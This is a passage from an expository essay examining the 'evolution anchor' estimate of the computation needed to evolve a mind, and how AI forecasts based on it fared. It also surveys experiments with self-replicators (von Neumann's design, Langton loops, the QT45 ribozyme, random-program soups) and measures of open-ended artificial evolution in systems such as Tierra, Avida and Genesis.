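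Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain, and report upper bounds of $2\times10^{40}$ and $6\times10^{40}$ FLOP. That change alone can't produce bounds this low. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs $5\times10^{13}$ FLOP per joule, and at that efficiency a billion years of the Earth's energy would allow about $2\times10^{47}$ FLOP. The reported bounds must therefore include other large reductions, such as counting only a small fraction of the sunlight, and they are only as reliable as those reductions.

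Still, energy provides a useful check on Cotra's estimate. A computer as efficient as the human brain would need 200 gigawatts to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, which is less than two millionths of the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Even an estimate thousands of times larger would require much less power than the Earth absorbs.

However, this kind of bound applies only to the computation that brains performed, and simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The most detailed neuron models in the table need up to $3\times10^{51}$ FLOP, which is more than all the sunlight could have powered even at a brain's efficiency. If evolving a mind required that much detail, Erdil's $10^{45}$ would not be an upper bound on the computation needed.

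### Paying for failed planets

If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in $N$, a programmer might have to simulate Earth's history about $N$ times. Erdil raised this problem in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. One reply was that running $N$ short searches side by side is much less useful than running one search $N$ times as long. A programmer can keep a simulation going past the point when a real planet would have become uninhabitable, so the computation needed may increase by a factor much smaller than $N$.

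Erdil used the hard-steps model to work out how much smaller. With $n$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the $n$th power of the time available, while that chance is small. So if the chance on a planet like Earth is $1/N$, multiplying the time by about $N^{1/n}$ makes success reasonably likely. Erdil takes $N$ to be $10^{20}$, based on Robin Hanson's model of how far apart civilisations that expand through space arise.

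| Hard steps | Extra time needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 times |
| 6 | About 2,000 times |
| 4 | 100,000 times |
| 2 | 10 billion times |
| 1 | $10^{20}$ times |

Ahuja and Schmidt list this correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which is right only if there were at least three or four hard steps. After allowing for environmental delays and a longer future for the biosphere, the estimates in the section on luck ranged from about 1.5 to 4 hard steps, which would make the correction between five and thirteen orders of magnitude. $N$ could also be much larger than $10^{20}$. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence case it is $10^{1000}$, and even with four hard steps the search would take $10^{250}$ times as long.

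Erdil also suggests that no correction may be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. But that spacing still allows one very hard step within those 10 million years. A better reason for optimism is that engineers can skip any hard steps in chemistry or cell biology.

### What an engineer could save

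All these corrections raise the cost or leave it the same. But evolution wasn't trying to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which an engineer could be less wasteful:

- Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. An engineer can make energy free.
- In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer can keep it alive long enough to find out.
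- Much of selection goes into other contests, such as those between parasites and immune systems.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't use what one mutation reveals about similar ones.
- A population can get stuck on a design that is only locally best. An engineer can notice this and supply a series of gradually harder tests.

They say that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP to the computation used in a billion GPT-6 Astra training runs, and a saving of 10 would reduce it to 10,000 runs. With a saving of 25, one modern AI chip could repeat all of evolution in about ten seconds.

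The computation that an engineered version of evolution would save is the least known number in the calculation, because measuring it would require running both natural evolution and the engineered version until each produced a mind. By contrast, we can estimate how much computation a simulated world would need, and physics limits how much energy was available on Earth. Adding up the listed savings doesn't work either, because they overlap and some of the apparent waste may have been useful. For example, if competition between animals drove the evolution of intelligence, removing that competition to save computation could stop intelligence from evolving.

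Selecting directly for intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom propose, could even increase the computation needed. Lehman and Stanley warn against this kind of selection because scoring progress towards a goal can lead the search into dead ends, as it did in their hard maze. A smooth series of intelligence tests would avoid this problem, but designing one might require knowing which early abilities lead to later ones.

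Starting later in history would save computation more predictably. An engineer who already had a working ape brain would need to repeat only the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Running the brains of 10 million individuals at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each for that long would take about $2\times10^{36}$ FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total but two billion times GPT-6 Astra's, and it excludes the computation needed to produce the ape brain.

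### The fate of the forecasts

Cotra used the evolution anchor as one of six estimates of the computation transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives their medians and weights. The lifetime anchor, the computation that one brain performs by the age of 32, had a median of $10^{28}$ FLOP and a weight of 5%. Three anchors based on training a neural network as powerful as a brain had medians from $10^{32}$ to $10^{37}$ FLOP and a combined weight of 65%. An anchor based on the size of the human genome had a median of $10^{33}$ FLOP and a weight of 10%. The evolution anchor also received 10%, and Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

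Cotra combined these with forecasts of how quickly computation would become affordable, and estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It attributes most of the error to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and acknowledged doing very little research on the subject. For the most advanced AI, the actual figure was about 200%.

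Together with faster growth in hardware and longer training runs, this meant that effective computation, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten puts human-level AI about twelve orders of magnitude away in Cotra's model. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and under 12 at 10.7-fold, so counting from 2020, human-level AI would arrive in 2032 instead of 2042. In Tom Davidson's later version of the model, correcting the growth rates moves the median date from 2043 to 2030.

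Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the whole method, partly because he expected new kinds of algorithm to make the calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had happened by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. But it accepts Yudkowsky's reasoning that the date would probably be earlier than Cotra estimated, because either existing methods would work quickly or people would find better ones.

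The forecast's wrong date is very weak evidence about the evolution anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing every anchor except a human-brain anchor for tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast. An error in how fast effective computation grows is also not evidence about how much computation evolution used. Finally, the forecast date was too late, but the evolution anchor is an upper bound, which is wrong only if the computation actually required is higher.

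### Whether evolution still sets an upper bound

In the forum discussion, one commenter dismissed the evolution anchor because it failed to predict the success of deep learning. Erdil answered that it was never meant as a best guess. An upper bound far above the true figure is still correct, though it isn't much use for planning.

For abilities that AI systems already have, the largest training runs give a much better upper bound of about $10^{27}$ FLOP, given a large supply of human-made data. Evolution's total is still relevant to someone who wants to build a mind without such data. But $10^{41}$ is an upper bound for that project only if a neuron model that needs little computation is good enough, simulating the world takes little more computation than simulating the brains, and no step that the engineer must repeat depended on great luck. Changing only the first assumption, by giving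 the worms' neurons realistic electrical behaviour, raises Cotra's total to about $4\times10^{45}$.

Some of Cotra's critics reasonably think that engineers could make up for such increases by searching more efficiently than nature did. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the weight of the evolution anchor to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than the methods engineers now use. But this is a reason to expect minds from gradient descent rather than from artificial evolution. Even on the favourable assumptions, engineers would have to cut the computation by 14 orders of magnitude to evolve a mind from the first neurons with the amount used in today's largest training run.

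## Whether self-replication can arise or be built in machines

Estimates that start with the first neurons assume animals that can already reproduce. Running evolution on a computer without a breeder also requires something that copies itself. An engineer can design a replicator or set up conditions in which one may appear by chance. Both approaches have worked in software, but how much they tell us about chemistry or physical machines depends on how much of the copying mechanism the designers built in.

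### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, describes two answers that he considered. The machine could examine itself and copy what it finds, or it could work from a written description. Von Neumann developed the second answer in detail, using four parts:

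- a constructor, which builds any machine from its description
- a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and gives the new description to the new machine
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller.

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the first three parts, and $\phi(X)$ is the description of $X$. The constructor builds a new $A+B+C$ from $\phi(A+B+C)$, and the copier makes a second $\phi(A+B+C)$. The controller then joins the new parts to the new description, so there are two complete machines.

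The machine has to both build from the description and copy it. If it only built from the description, its offspring would have no description and couldn't reproduce. Adding a description of the description wouldn't help, because that would need its own description, and so on forever. If the machine only copied the description, it would never build another machine.

This design also allows inheritance. Suppose the description includes an extra tool that the machine doesn't need for reproduction. An error in that part of the description gives the offspring a different tool, and the copier passes the error on to later generations. Damage to the parent's own tool isn't inherited, because the constructor works from the description. Cells do something similar when they read DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide. Von Neumann worked out this design before Watson and Crick described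 the structure of DNA in 1953.

Von Neumann set his self-replicating machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state by the same rule, depending on the states of their neighbours. Each cell had 29 possible states. The design was so large that nobody had run it through a full cycle of reproduction as of 2005, according to Nehaniv.

Von Neumann required a self-replicating machine to be able to carry out any computation and build any pattern from a description. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) explains that he did this to exclude trivial cases, such as red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call reproduction.

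A world in which computers are possible doesn't have to allow self-replicators, even though programmers can write programs that print their own text. Cotler and colleagues proved this by constructing a cellular automaton in which the heads of simple computers move along a line of cells, reading and writing as they go. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head that reaches a cell marked by another head stops for good. A single head can still carry out any computation, but it can't pass information to another, so no working pattern can multiply without limit.

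This world is contrived, and better-known ones such as Conway's Game of Life do allow self-replicators. Cotler and colleagues also prove that a cellular automaton must allow them if it meets the stricter standard of being able to simulate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension piece by piece. Their counterexample shows that being able to compute a description of a machine is different from being able to build the machine, but it doesn't suggest that replicators are rarely possible.

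### Loops that copy themselves

In 1984 Christopher Langton produced a much smaller replicator by dropping the requirements for universal computation and construction. His pattern is a loop of cells with instructions circulating round it. The instructions make an arm grow and turn until it closes into a second loop, and a copy of the instructions passes into that loop. The instructions are therefore both executed and copied, as in von Neumann's design. The starting pattern has 86 cells, and the first offspring appears after 151 steps.

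Langton's loops fill the available space with copies of themselves and then stop reproducing. Hiroki Sayama changed the rules so that loops dissolve when they can no longer reproduce, which frees space for others. In a further version, the evoloop, loops vary in size, offspring inherit that size, and encounters between loops affect which ones survive. According to Nehaniv, the evoloop is apparently the first convincing case of evolution in a cellular automaton. It is deterministic, so evolution doesn't require random mutation.

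These loops show that self-replication needs far less machinery than von Neumann used. However, Langton and Sayama could choose the laws of their worlds to suit the loops, which nobody can do for a physical machine.

### Replicators made of matter

A physical replicator has to find materials and energy and make its parts accurately enough for the copy to work, whereas a pattern on a grid can turn an empty cell into any part it needs. Bacteria show that physical replication is possible. A 1980 NASA report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, discussed lunar factories that would reproduce and maintain themselves, but nobody has built one. Nehaniv notes that sending instructions for using local materials would be more economical than sending all the materials.

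Chemists are closer to a replicator, though of a much simpler kind. Some strands of RNA, called ribozymes, can fold up and act as enzymes. A ribozyme that copied RNA could serve as both the copier and the description, and it would need no constructor because a new strand folds by itself.

Until recently, the ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 nucleotides long and couldn't copy themselves. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found one only 45 nucleotides long, called QT45. Copying RNA takes two steps. The ribozyme first builds the strand's complement, then copies the complement to reproduce the original. QT45 can do both steps on its own sequence, joining pieces of three nucleotides at a time.

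It does so very slowly, with a yield of about 0.2% per step after 72 days in ice at −7 °C. Under the team's standard conditions, half of the QT45 molecules break down in about 117 days. At that rate, about a third would break down in 72 days, much faster than the population could replace them.

Gianni and colleagues also ran the steps in separate reactions. In the second step, QT45 strands tended to stick to the complements they were supposed to copy, forming inactive double strands. To overcome this, the team added a ready-made piece of six nucleotides that helped keep the complement open. Accuracy is another problem. QT45 copied 94.1% of nucleotides correctly when making its complement from a mixture of all possible three-letter pieces, and about 11% of the finished strands had no errors. In the team's model, fewer than 0.5% of the molecules in a population copied this inaccurately would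 still work. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has achieved, the share would be about 12%.

By August 2026, ribozymes that use three-letter pieces had made full-length copies of themselves, but none had done so from single nucleotides, according to *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues, 2026). Another ribozyme can sustain an evolving population of a different, smaller ribozyme. This goes beyond Spiegelman's experiment, which relied on a protein enzyme, but the ribozyme that does the copying isn't part of the population that evolves. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* acknowledges that systems like QT45 may still be far from open-ended evolution.

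Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one in $10^{16}$ random strands would fold and work as QT45 does. That many strands of this length weigh only about a quarter of a milligram, so something like QT45 could have formed by chance. The team also found QT45's ancestor and two unrelated ribozymes of the same kind in a pool of just $1.2\times10^{13}$ sequences, which suggests that small copying ribozymes are much more common than the estimate for QT45 alone implies.

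Getting strands of this length at all is the harder problem. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome* argues that even 40 to 50 nucleotides may be too long to arise spontaneously from a prebiotic mixture. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, adds that a single ribozyme can't copy itself because it can't be the enzyme and the template at once, so it needs other strands with the right sequence. Higgs therefore thinks that RNA first replicated without any enzyme, and considers the evidence for this strong but incomplete. In one proposal, short overlapping fragments in a mixture extend each other. In simulations of this, patterns of 12 to 20 nucleotides could replicate stably, but one of 44 barely could, even under the most favourable assumptions.

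### Replicators from random programs

In simulations, researchers can watch for a first replicator to arise instead of supplying one. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte string, ran it, and split it in two again. Programs could therefore rewrite themselves and their partners as they ran, and no fitness function scored them.

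The programming language is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of these copy a byte from one position to another. A replicator can be a short loop that copies a byte, moves the reading and writing positions, and repeats until it has written itself over its partner. One that appeared in the experiment copied itself backwards, which still reproduced its code exactly because the code was a palindrome.

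In 40% of 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators took over the population within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this by measuring how far they could compress the contents of memory, since copies compress much better than random bytes. Replicators took over about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. They took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

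Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since revised that conclusion. The team, which includes two of the original researchers, built a detector that tests directly whether a program copies itself, so they could separate the first appearance of a replicator from its later spread. They then compared the interacting programs with randomly generated ones.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
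|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions 64 bytes apart, one at the start of each program, so that a program doesn't have to line them up before copying.

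Generating whole programs from scratch changes far more bytes than interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating programs gradually. Mutation needed 200 to 440 million programs to produce a replicator, 40 to 90 times as many as interaction, when all byte values were equally likely and it made about as many changes as interaction does. With the best mixture of bytes, it needed at most a million. So interaction helps, apparently by making useful bytes more common, but a designer can help more by choosing the mixture. Interaction is still essential for spreading, since a replicator has to overwrite other programs to become common.

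The choice of language matters even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to another point in the program if the result is zero or negative. No replicators appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they put a handwritten replicator into the population, its copies often took over, so replicators can spread in SUBLEQ once one exists.

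The length of the replicator explains much of this. Getting three particular bytes right by chance takes about 17 million attempts on average, which is close to the 29 million random programs in the table. Getting 25 right would take about $10^{60}$. The true odds are better, because replicators can take different forms, but no computer could run enough random programs to close a gap that large.

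### Learning to copy and to calculate

Replicators in these experiments do little except copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs could also evolve to do something useful. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the instructions of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. They divided the programs equally among 32 niches, each with a different polynomial to calculate, such as $2n$, $n^2+n$ or $n^3$. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by adding repeatedly.

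The experiment ran for a million epochs. In each epoch:

1. Every program has a 1 in 64 chance that the computer replaces one of its bytes with a random one.
2. The computer pairs up programs. The partner is usually a neighbour in the same niche, but with a probability of 5% it comes from anywhere in the whole population.
3. The computer tests the first program of each pair on three numbers from 0 to 15. If all the answers are right, the pair interacts with a probability between 0.7 and 1, depending on how quickly the program ran. Otherwise the probability is 0.3.
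4. If the pair interacts, the computer joins the two programs, runs the result for up to 512 instructions, and splits it.

A program that solves its task gets more chances to interact, but passing the test doesn't copy it. If it can't copy itself, a replicator eventually overwrites it.

Replicators still appeared reliably. The first type to become common used a long chain of instructions that wrote two bytes at a time into the partner's memory. Copying 32 bytes this way without a loop takes up the whole program, leaving no room for calculation. The number of solved tasks therefore fell as this type replaced programs that could calculate.

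A more compact type of replicator later took over. It used the Z80 instruction LDIR, which copies a block of memory, and can work with as few as four bytes. The other 28 bytes could then hold code for the task, and the number of solved tasks rose.

The compact type also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly, even though every selected pair interacted in those runs. It took over partly because it survives mutation better. A random change to one of its spare bytes doesn't stop it from copying, whereas the bulky type needs nearly all its bytes.

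Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two similar instructions. Programs instead evolved a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time. This replicator consistently became dominant when there were tasks, but without tasks it had still not fully taken over after ten million epochs. Selecting programs for their ability to calculate changed how they reproduced, although the researchers never rewarded any particular way of copying.

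Programs also evolved to save time in the test. Many stopped as soon as they had the answer, and a few stopped only during the test. Those few used one of the processor's registers, a small store for a single number. It held the test input, which was usually above zero, during the test and always held zero during interactions. The researchers had not intended the register as a signal, but programs that responded to it could skip unnecessary work in the test and still copy themselves later.

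### Why linked niches did better

Populations with completely separate niches solved only linear polynomials. When 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, some populations also solved quadratic and cubic ones. Raising this share to 50% worsened results on the harder tasks, presumably because so much material from other niches kept overwriting local progress.

To check that the separate niches weren't too small, Cicala and colleagues ran each task separately with all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one niche. These isolated populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Rewarding answers for being numerically close to the right one made no significant difference.

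The linked niches did much better because solutions to some tasks served as stepping stones to others. Cicala and colleagues traced which niches had supplied the ancestors of successful programs, and used a common route to design a training sequence that went from $2n$ to $n^2+n$, then $2n^2+n$, and then cubics. This sequence worked much better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that began with $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$.

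On a Z80, $n^2+n$ can be easier to compute than $n^2$. Since $n^2+n$ equals $n(n+1)$, a program can calculate it by adding $n$ to a running total in a loop that runs $n+1$ times. One evolved program for $n^2$ did this and then subtracted $n$. Ordering the tasks by how simple they look on paper would have put these two the wrong way round.

As with POET's courses, the useful stepping stones were hard to plan. Every niche had a fixed goal, so the experiment compared pursuing one goal in isolation with pursuing many related goals with occasional exchange. It is not evidence for abandoning goals. Partial credit was also a poor measure of progress, because a program can produce a numerically close answer without containing any of the right steps. A better scoring method might have helped the isolated populations more.

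Self-replication itself gave no advantage in solving tasks. In another set of runs, the computer copied the first program of an interacting pair over the second, so programs no longer needed to copy themselves. The table gives the share of 2,000 runs that solved the harder tasks.

| Tasks | Programs had to evolve copying | The computer did the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomials | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
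| Cubic polynomials | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Built-in copying left all 32 bytes free for calculation and made no errors. At every mutation rate the researchers tried, programs that had to copy themselves reached each solution from a wider variety of earlier tasks. That variety might matter in a longer or richer experiment, but here it didn't make up for the lost space and unreliable copying. An engineer who only wants programs that solve problems would do better to build the copying in.

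### What the designers supplied

The researchers provided an environment in which replicators could be very short, though they didn't write the replicators themselves. The four-byte version on the Z80 works because one instruction does nearly all the copying, and because the processor starts each run with its reading position at the beginning of the program. The replicator only has to set the writing position to byte 32, where its partner begins. Four particular bytes turn up by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and a full run of the experiment includes about 8 billion mutations. Not every mutation is a fresh attempt at those four bytes, but chance alone could plausibly produce a replicator this short.

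The same needs are much harder to meet in a test tube, even with chemists to help.

| What a replicator needs | Programs on the Z80 | QT45 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to copy | One instruction copies the whole program | The strand has to fold into a working enzyme |
| Material for the copy | The partner's 32 bytes, always in the right place | Pieces of RNA that chemists prepare |
| Energy | Up to 512 free instructions per interaction | Chemical energy stored in those pieces |
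| Separation from the copy | The computer splits the pair | The two strands tend to stick together |
| Time to reproduce | Memory that changes only through mutation or when a program writes to it | A strand that slowly breaks down |

These advantages limit what we can learn about the origin of life from the digital experiments. The experiments show that selection can start without anyone specifying a goal, provided that some replicator is short enough to arise by chance and has other material to overwrite. The first replicator therefore doesn't need an evolved ancestor. But the experiments don't show how short the simplest chemical replicator is or how often a young planet would produce one. If researchers had tried only SUBLEQ, they might have concluded that replicators almost never arise. RNA research is better evidence on both questions, but it hasn't yet produced a molecule that sustains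 its own replication.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about machines that reproduce physically. A program that overwrites its neighbour doesn't build the memory it writes to or the processor that runs it. A machine that copied those too would need something like a chip factory and a way to copy the factory. Von Neumann's design explains how such a machine could organise its own reproduction, but not how it could make the parts.

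None of this prevents evolution inside a computer, because designers can build copying in. In Horiguchi and Sayama's *Hash Chemistry* (2026), for example, the software copies the higher-scoring of two competing patterns over the other. But a built-in method of copying can't evolve. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, the switch from bulky to compact replicators made room for more complicated calculations, and a system with a fixed copier can't make that kind of change.

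## Whether artificial evolution without a goal keeps producing new things

Programs that copy themselves can evolve without a goal, but they won't necessarily keep evolving new things. Thomas Ray built *Tierra* hoping they would. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he explained that he had skipped the origin of life and started with a handwritten replicator. He wanted to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major groups of animals appeared in a short time.

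### Parasites and cheats in *Tierra*

Ray expected ordinary machine code to evolve badly because almost any random change breaks a program. He therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions and a way of jumping around in memory that tolerates random changes better. A *Tierra* program jumps by giving a short pattern, such as 0001, rather than the numbered address an ordinary program uses. The computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. No program can write to another program's memory, but a program can run another's code if its search ends there.

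The first program had 80 instructions. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of them did nothing when they ran. They formed twelve groups of four, each marking a place the program needed to find, such as its own beginning or end. The program measured itself once, then repeatedly requested memory for a daughter program, copied itself there and released the copy.

These searches let the parasites described earlier borrow a neighbour's copying code. Some hosts went beyond resisting parasites and became hyperparasites, which took a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, by passing control of the processor among their members. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, there then evolved a cheat that accepted control from the group and didn't give it back.

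Ray described this as open-ended evolution, though he admitted that it fell far short of the Cambrian explosion. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, later measured whether the programs had become more complex. Length is a poor measure, because a long program may consist mostly of junk. Standish instead counted how many different programs behave in the same way. If a program has $\ell$ instructions and $\omega$ programs of that length behave identically, its complexity in instructions is roughly:

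$$C=\ell-\log_{32}\omega$$

For example, if 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything, there are $32^{20}$ equivalent programs and the complexity is 60.

Standish ran *Tierra* for six billion instructions and gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, so that length was no disadvantage. The longest program grew to 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types Standish measured was more complex than the 80-instruction ancestor, which had a complexity score of 70. A 397-instruction program that appeared just over halfway through the run scored only 34. Standish notes that the run wasn't especially long, and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the junk code.

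### Complex functions in *Avida*

*Avida* is a similar system in which experimenters can also set tasks. A program that performs a logic function on the numbers it receives earns extra processor time, so it copies itself faster. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used *Avida* in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether mutation and selection can produce functions that require many instructions working together.

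When selection also favoured simpler functions, populations often evolved complex functions by building on them. No particular simpler function was essential, so different populations could take different routes. The first program to perform a complex function differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, because the parent already had most of the necessary code.

This is good evidence that blind mutation can assemble a complicated ability in small steps, but weaker evidence about evolution without a goal, because the experimenters chose which functions to reward. Once a population can perform all of those functions, it gets no reward for new ones.

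According to Standish, researchers had long recognised that neither system was open-ended and thought both quickly exhausted a fairly simple environment. Newer systems have mostly had the same problem. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) says that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

### Measuring open-endedness

Before researchers can say that a system has levelled off, they need to decide which quantity should have kept rising. One well-known test from the 1990s measures evolutionary activity. The researcher chooses some components, such as genes, and records how long each persists. A useful gene should last longer than a useless one, so the system passes if new components keep becoming established.

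*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers this the best method available, but objects that it doesn't distinguish new activity that builds on earlier changes from new activity that doesn't. A population that kept replacing one simple gene with another forever could pass. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, add that researchers have to choose the components in advance, and that a component can acquire a new function without the test detecting it. They also find MODES, a newer set of measures, hard to apply widely because some of the measures make sense only in *Avida*.

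Many measures of complexity count a genome or behaviour as complex if it is hard to compress, so an organism that behaves at random can get the highest score. Standish's measure avoids this by treating all meaningless programs as equivalent, which gives them a complexity of zero. But measuring the 26 types this way took nearly eight years of processor time.

López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure that requires both change and persistence. A system scores high if it settles into a lasting cycle of states, leaves it and settles into another. It scores zero if it stays in one cycle or produces endless novelty without settling. They present the measure as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, not a complete test.

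Another approach is to use an algorithm to identify what is new. Packard and colleagues describe a study of patents in which an algorithm grouped related inventions into clusters as the data arrived. A new kind of technology counted as interesting if it was statistically distinct enough for the algorithm to detect. This makes "interesting" measurable for patents, but a different algorithm might find different clusters.

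A single measure is probably not enough to tell whether artificial evolution keeps producing new things. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) followed a digital lineage and found only loose links between those three properties. A population can therefore become better adapted without becoming more complex, or keep changing without doing either.

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds of novelty that these measures tend to mix together. Suppose a virtual world contains crawling creatures. A creature with slightly longer limbs is an exploratory novelty, because it only changes a value that could already vary. The first creature to walk might be an expansive novelty, because walking is a new way of moving along the ground. The first to fly would be transformational. Most people would say that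 a world that produced only new limb lengths had stalled, even if it kept producing them for billions of years.

### Genesis

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tests what happens when an evolving system starts with a fitness function and gradually reduces that function's weight to zero. The system's 512 agents live on a grid where two background chemicals react and spread. Each agent has a genome that determines whether it moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing. A genome of length $|G|$ has a basic upkeep of $0.005\,|G|^{1.5}$, so one that is four times as long needs eight times as much. The system rejects offspring whose upkeep is too high.

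Two other mechanisms sustain the population. One tightens or relaxes the limits so that 70% to 90% of the agents remain viable. The other stores unusual genomes, thins out lineages that become too dominant, and reintroduces stored genomes when novelty runs low.

Sharma ran the system 12 times for 10,000 generations. In seven runs, evolution remained active after the fitness function was gone, meaning that at least 10% of changes to genomes typically lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 82%. In all seven, complexity levelled off at between 140 and 155 on a compression-based measure. No Genesis experiment had yet met Sharma's stricter standard for open-endedness, which requires complexity to keep rising.

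The system has no fitness function, but a designer still chose the criteria for survival. Sharma writes that it chooses survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, their success at acquiring resources and the stability of their interactions, without combining these into one score. The store of unusual genomes also helps maintain variety. When Sharma switched off either this store or the mechanism that adjusts the limits, more than 90% of runs failed.

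Sharma then tested whether complexity would rise above the plateau if organisms could change their environment, as beavers do when they build dams. In ten runs, agents could secrete a long-lasting chemical into their surroundings. In ten control runs, they used the same energy to secrete it, but the computer didn't add it to the world. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, and the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both.

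The control is good because it separates the effect of the chemical from the effect of making it. But the result may not generalise to other worlds. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) lists the background chemicals and the agent's own energy among the things an agent can sense, but not the secreted chemical. If agents couldn't detect it, they couldn't respond to it. In Chromaria, by contrast, creatures' bodies gave later creatures new colours to match, and diversity increased.

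Later versions of Genesis use neural networks that can grow, and protect new types of network from immediate competition. In one run, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations while their environments also evolved. When Sharma limited networks to 52 nodes, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations and only 3 species remained, compared with 12 in the run without a limit. This suggests that the size limit mattered, but both runs used the same random seed, so the result might not hold for other seeds.

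Sharma concludes that the larger networks were useful and not just bloated. However, removing up to 80% of the connections in the 467-node network didn't harm its performance, although it failed when Sharma removed 90%. It seems to me that the network had many more connections than it needed.

### Foraging in large worlds

To study the effect of scale, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute built grid worlds with over a million cells and populations of over 60,000 (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Each agent inherits a small neural network from its parent, with random changes. Agents receive no reward and don't learn during their lives. To survive and reproduce, they have to collect water, energy and biomass (the material agents are made of).

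In one world, the map is part sea and part beach. Agents that wander inland without a sense of direction tend to die of thirst, and their bodies stay there. In a typical run, this gradually moved nearly all the biomass from the sea to the land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. But the bodies were also a huge supply of food for any agent that could walk inland and find its way back.

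With a compass, agents evolved to do that. In another typical run, some agents began making trips inland at around 150,000 steps. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps.

Agents with a compass evolved the behaviour in all four runs at every world size from 256 by 256 cells upwards, but less consistently in smaller worlds. In the largest world, 1,024 by 1,024 cells, agents without a compass evolved it in only one of four runs. At 512 by 512 cells, agents with a compass evolved it in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent on the island can always reach water by walking straight east or west, whereas no such simple rule works around a lake.

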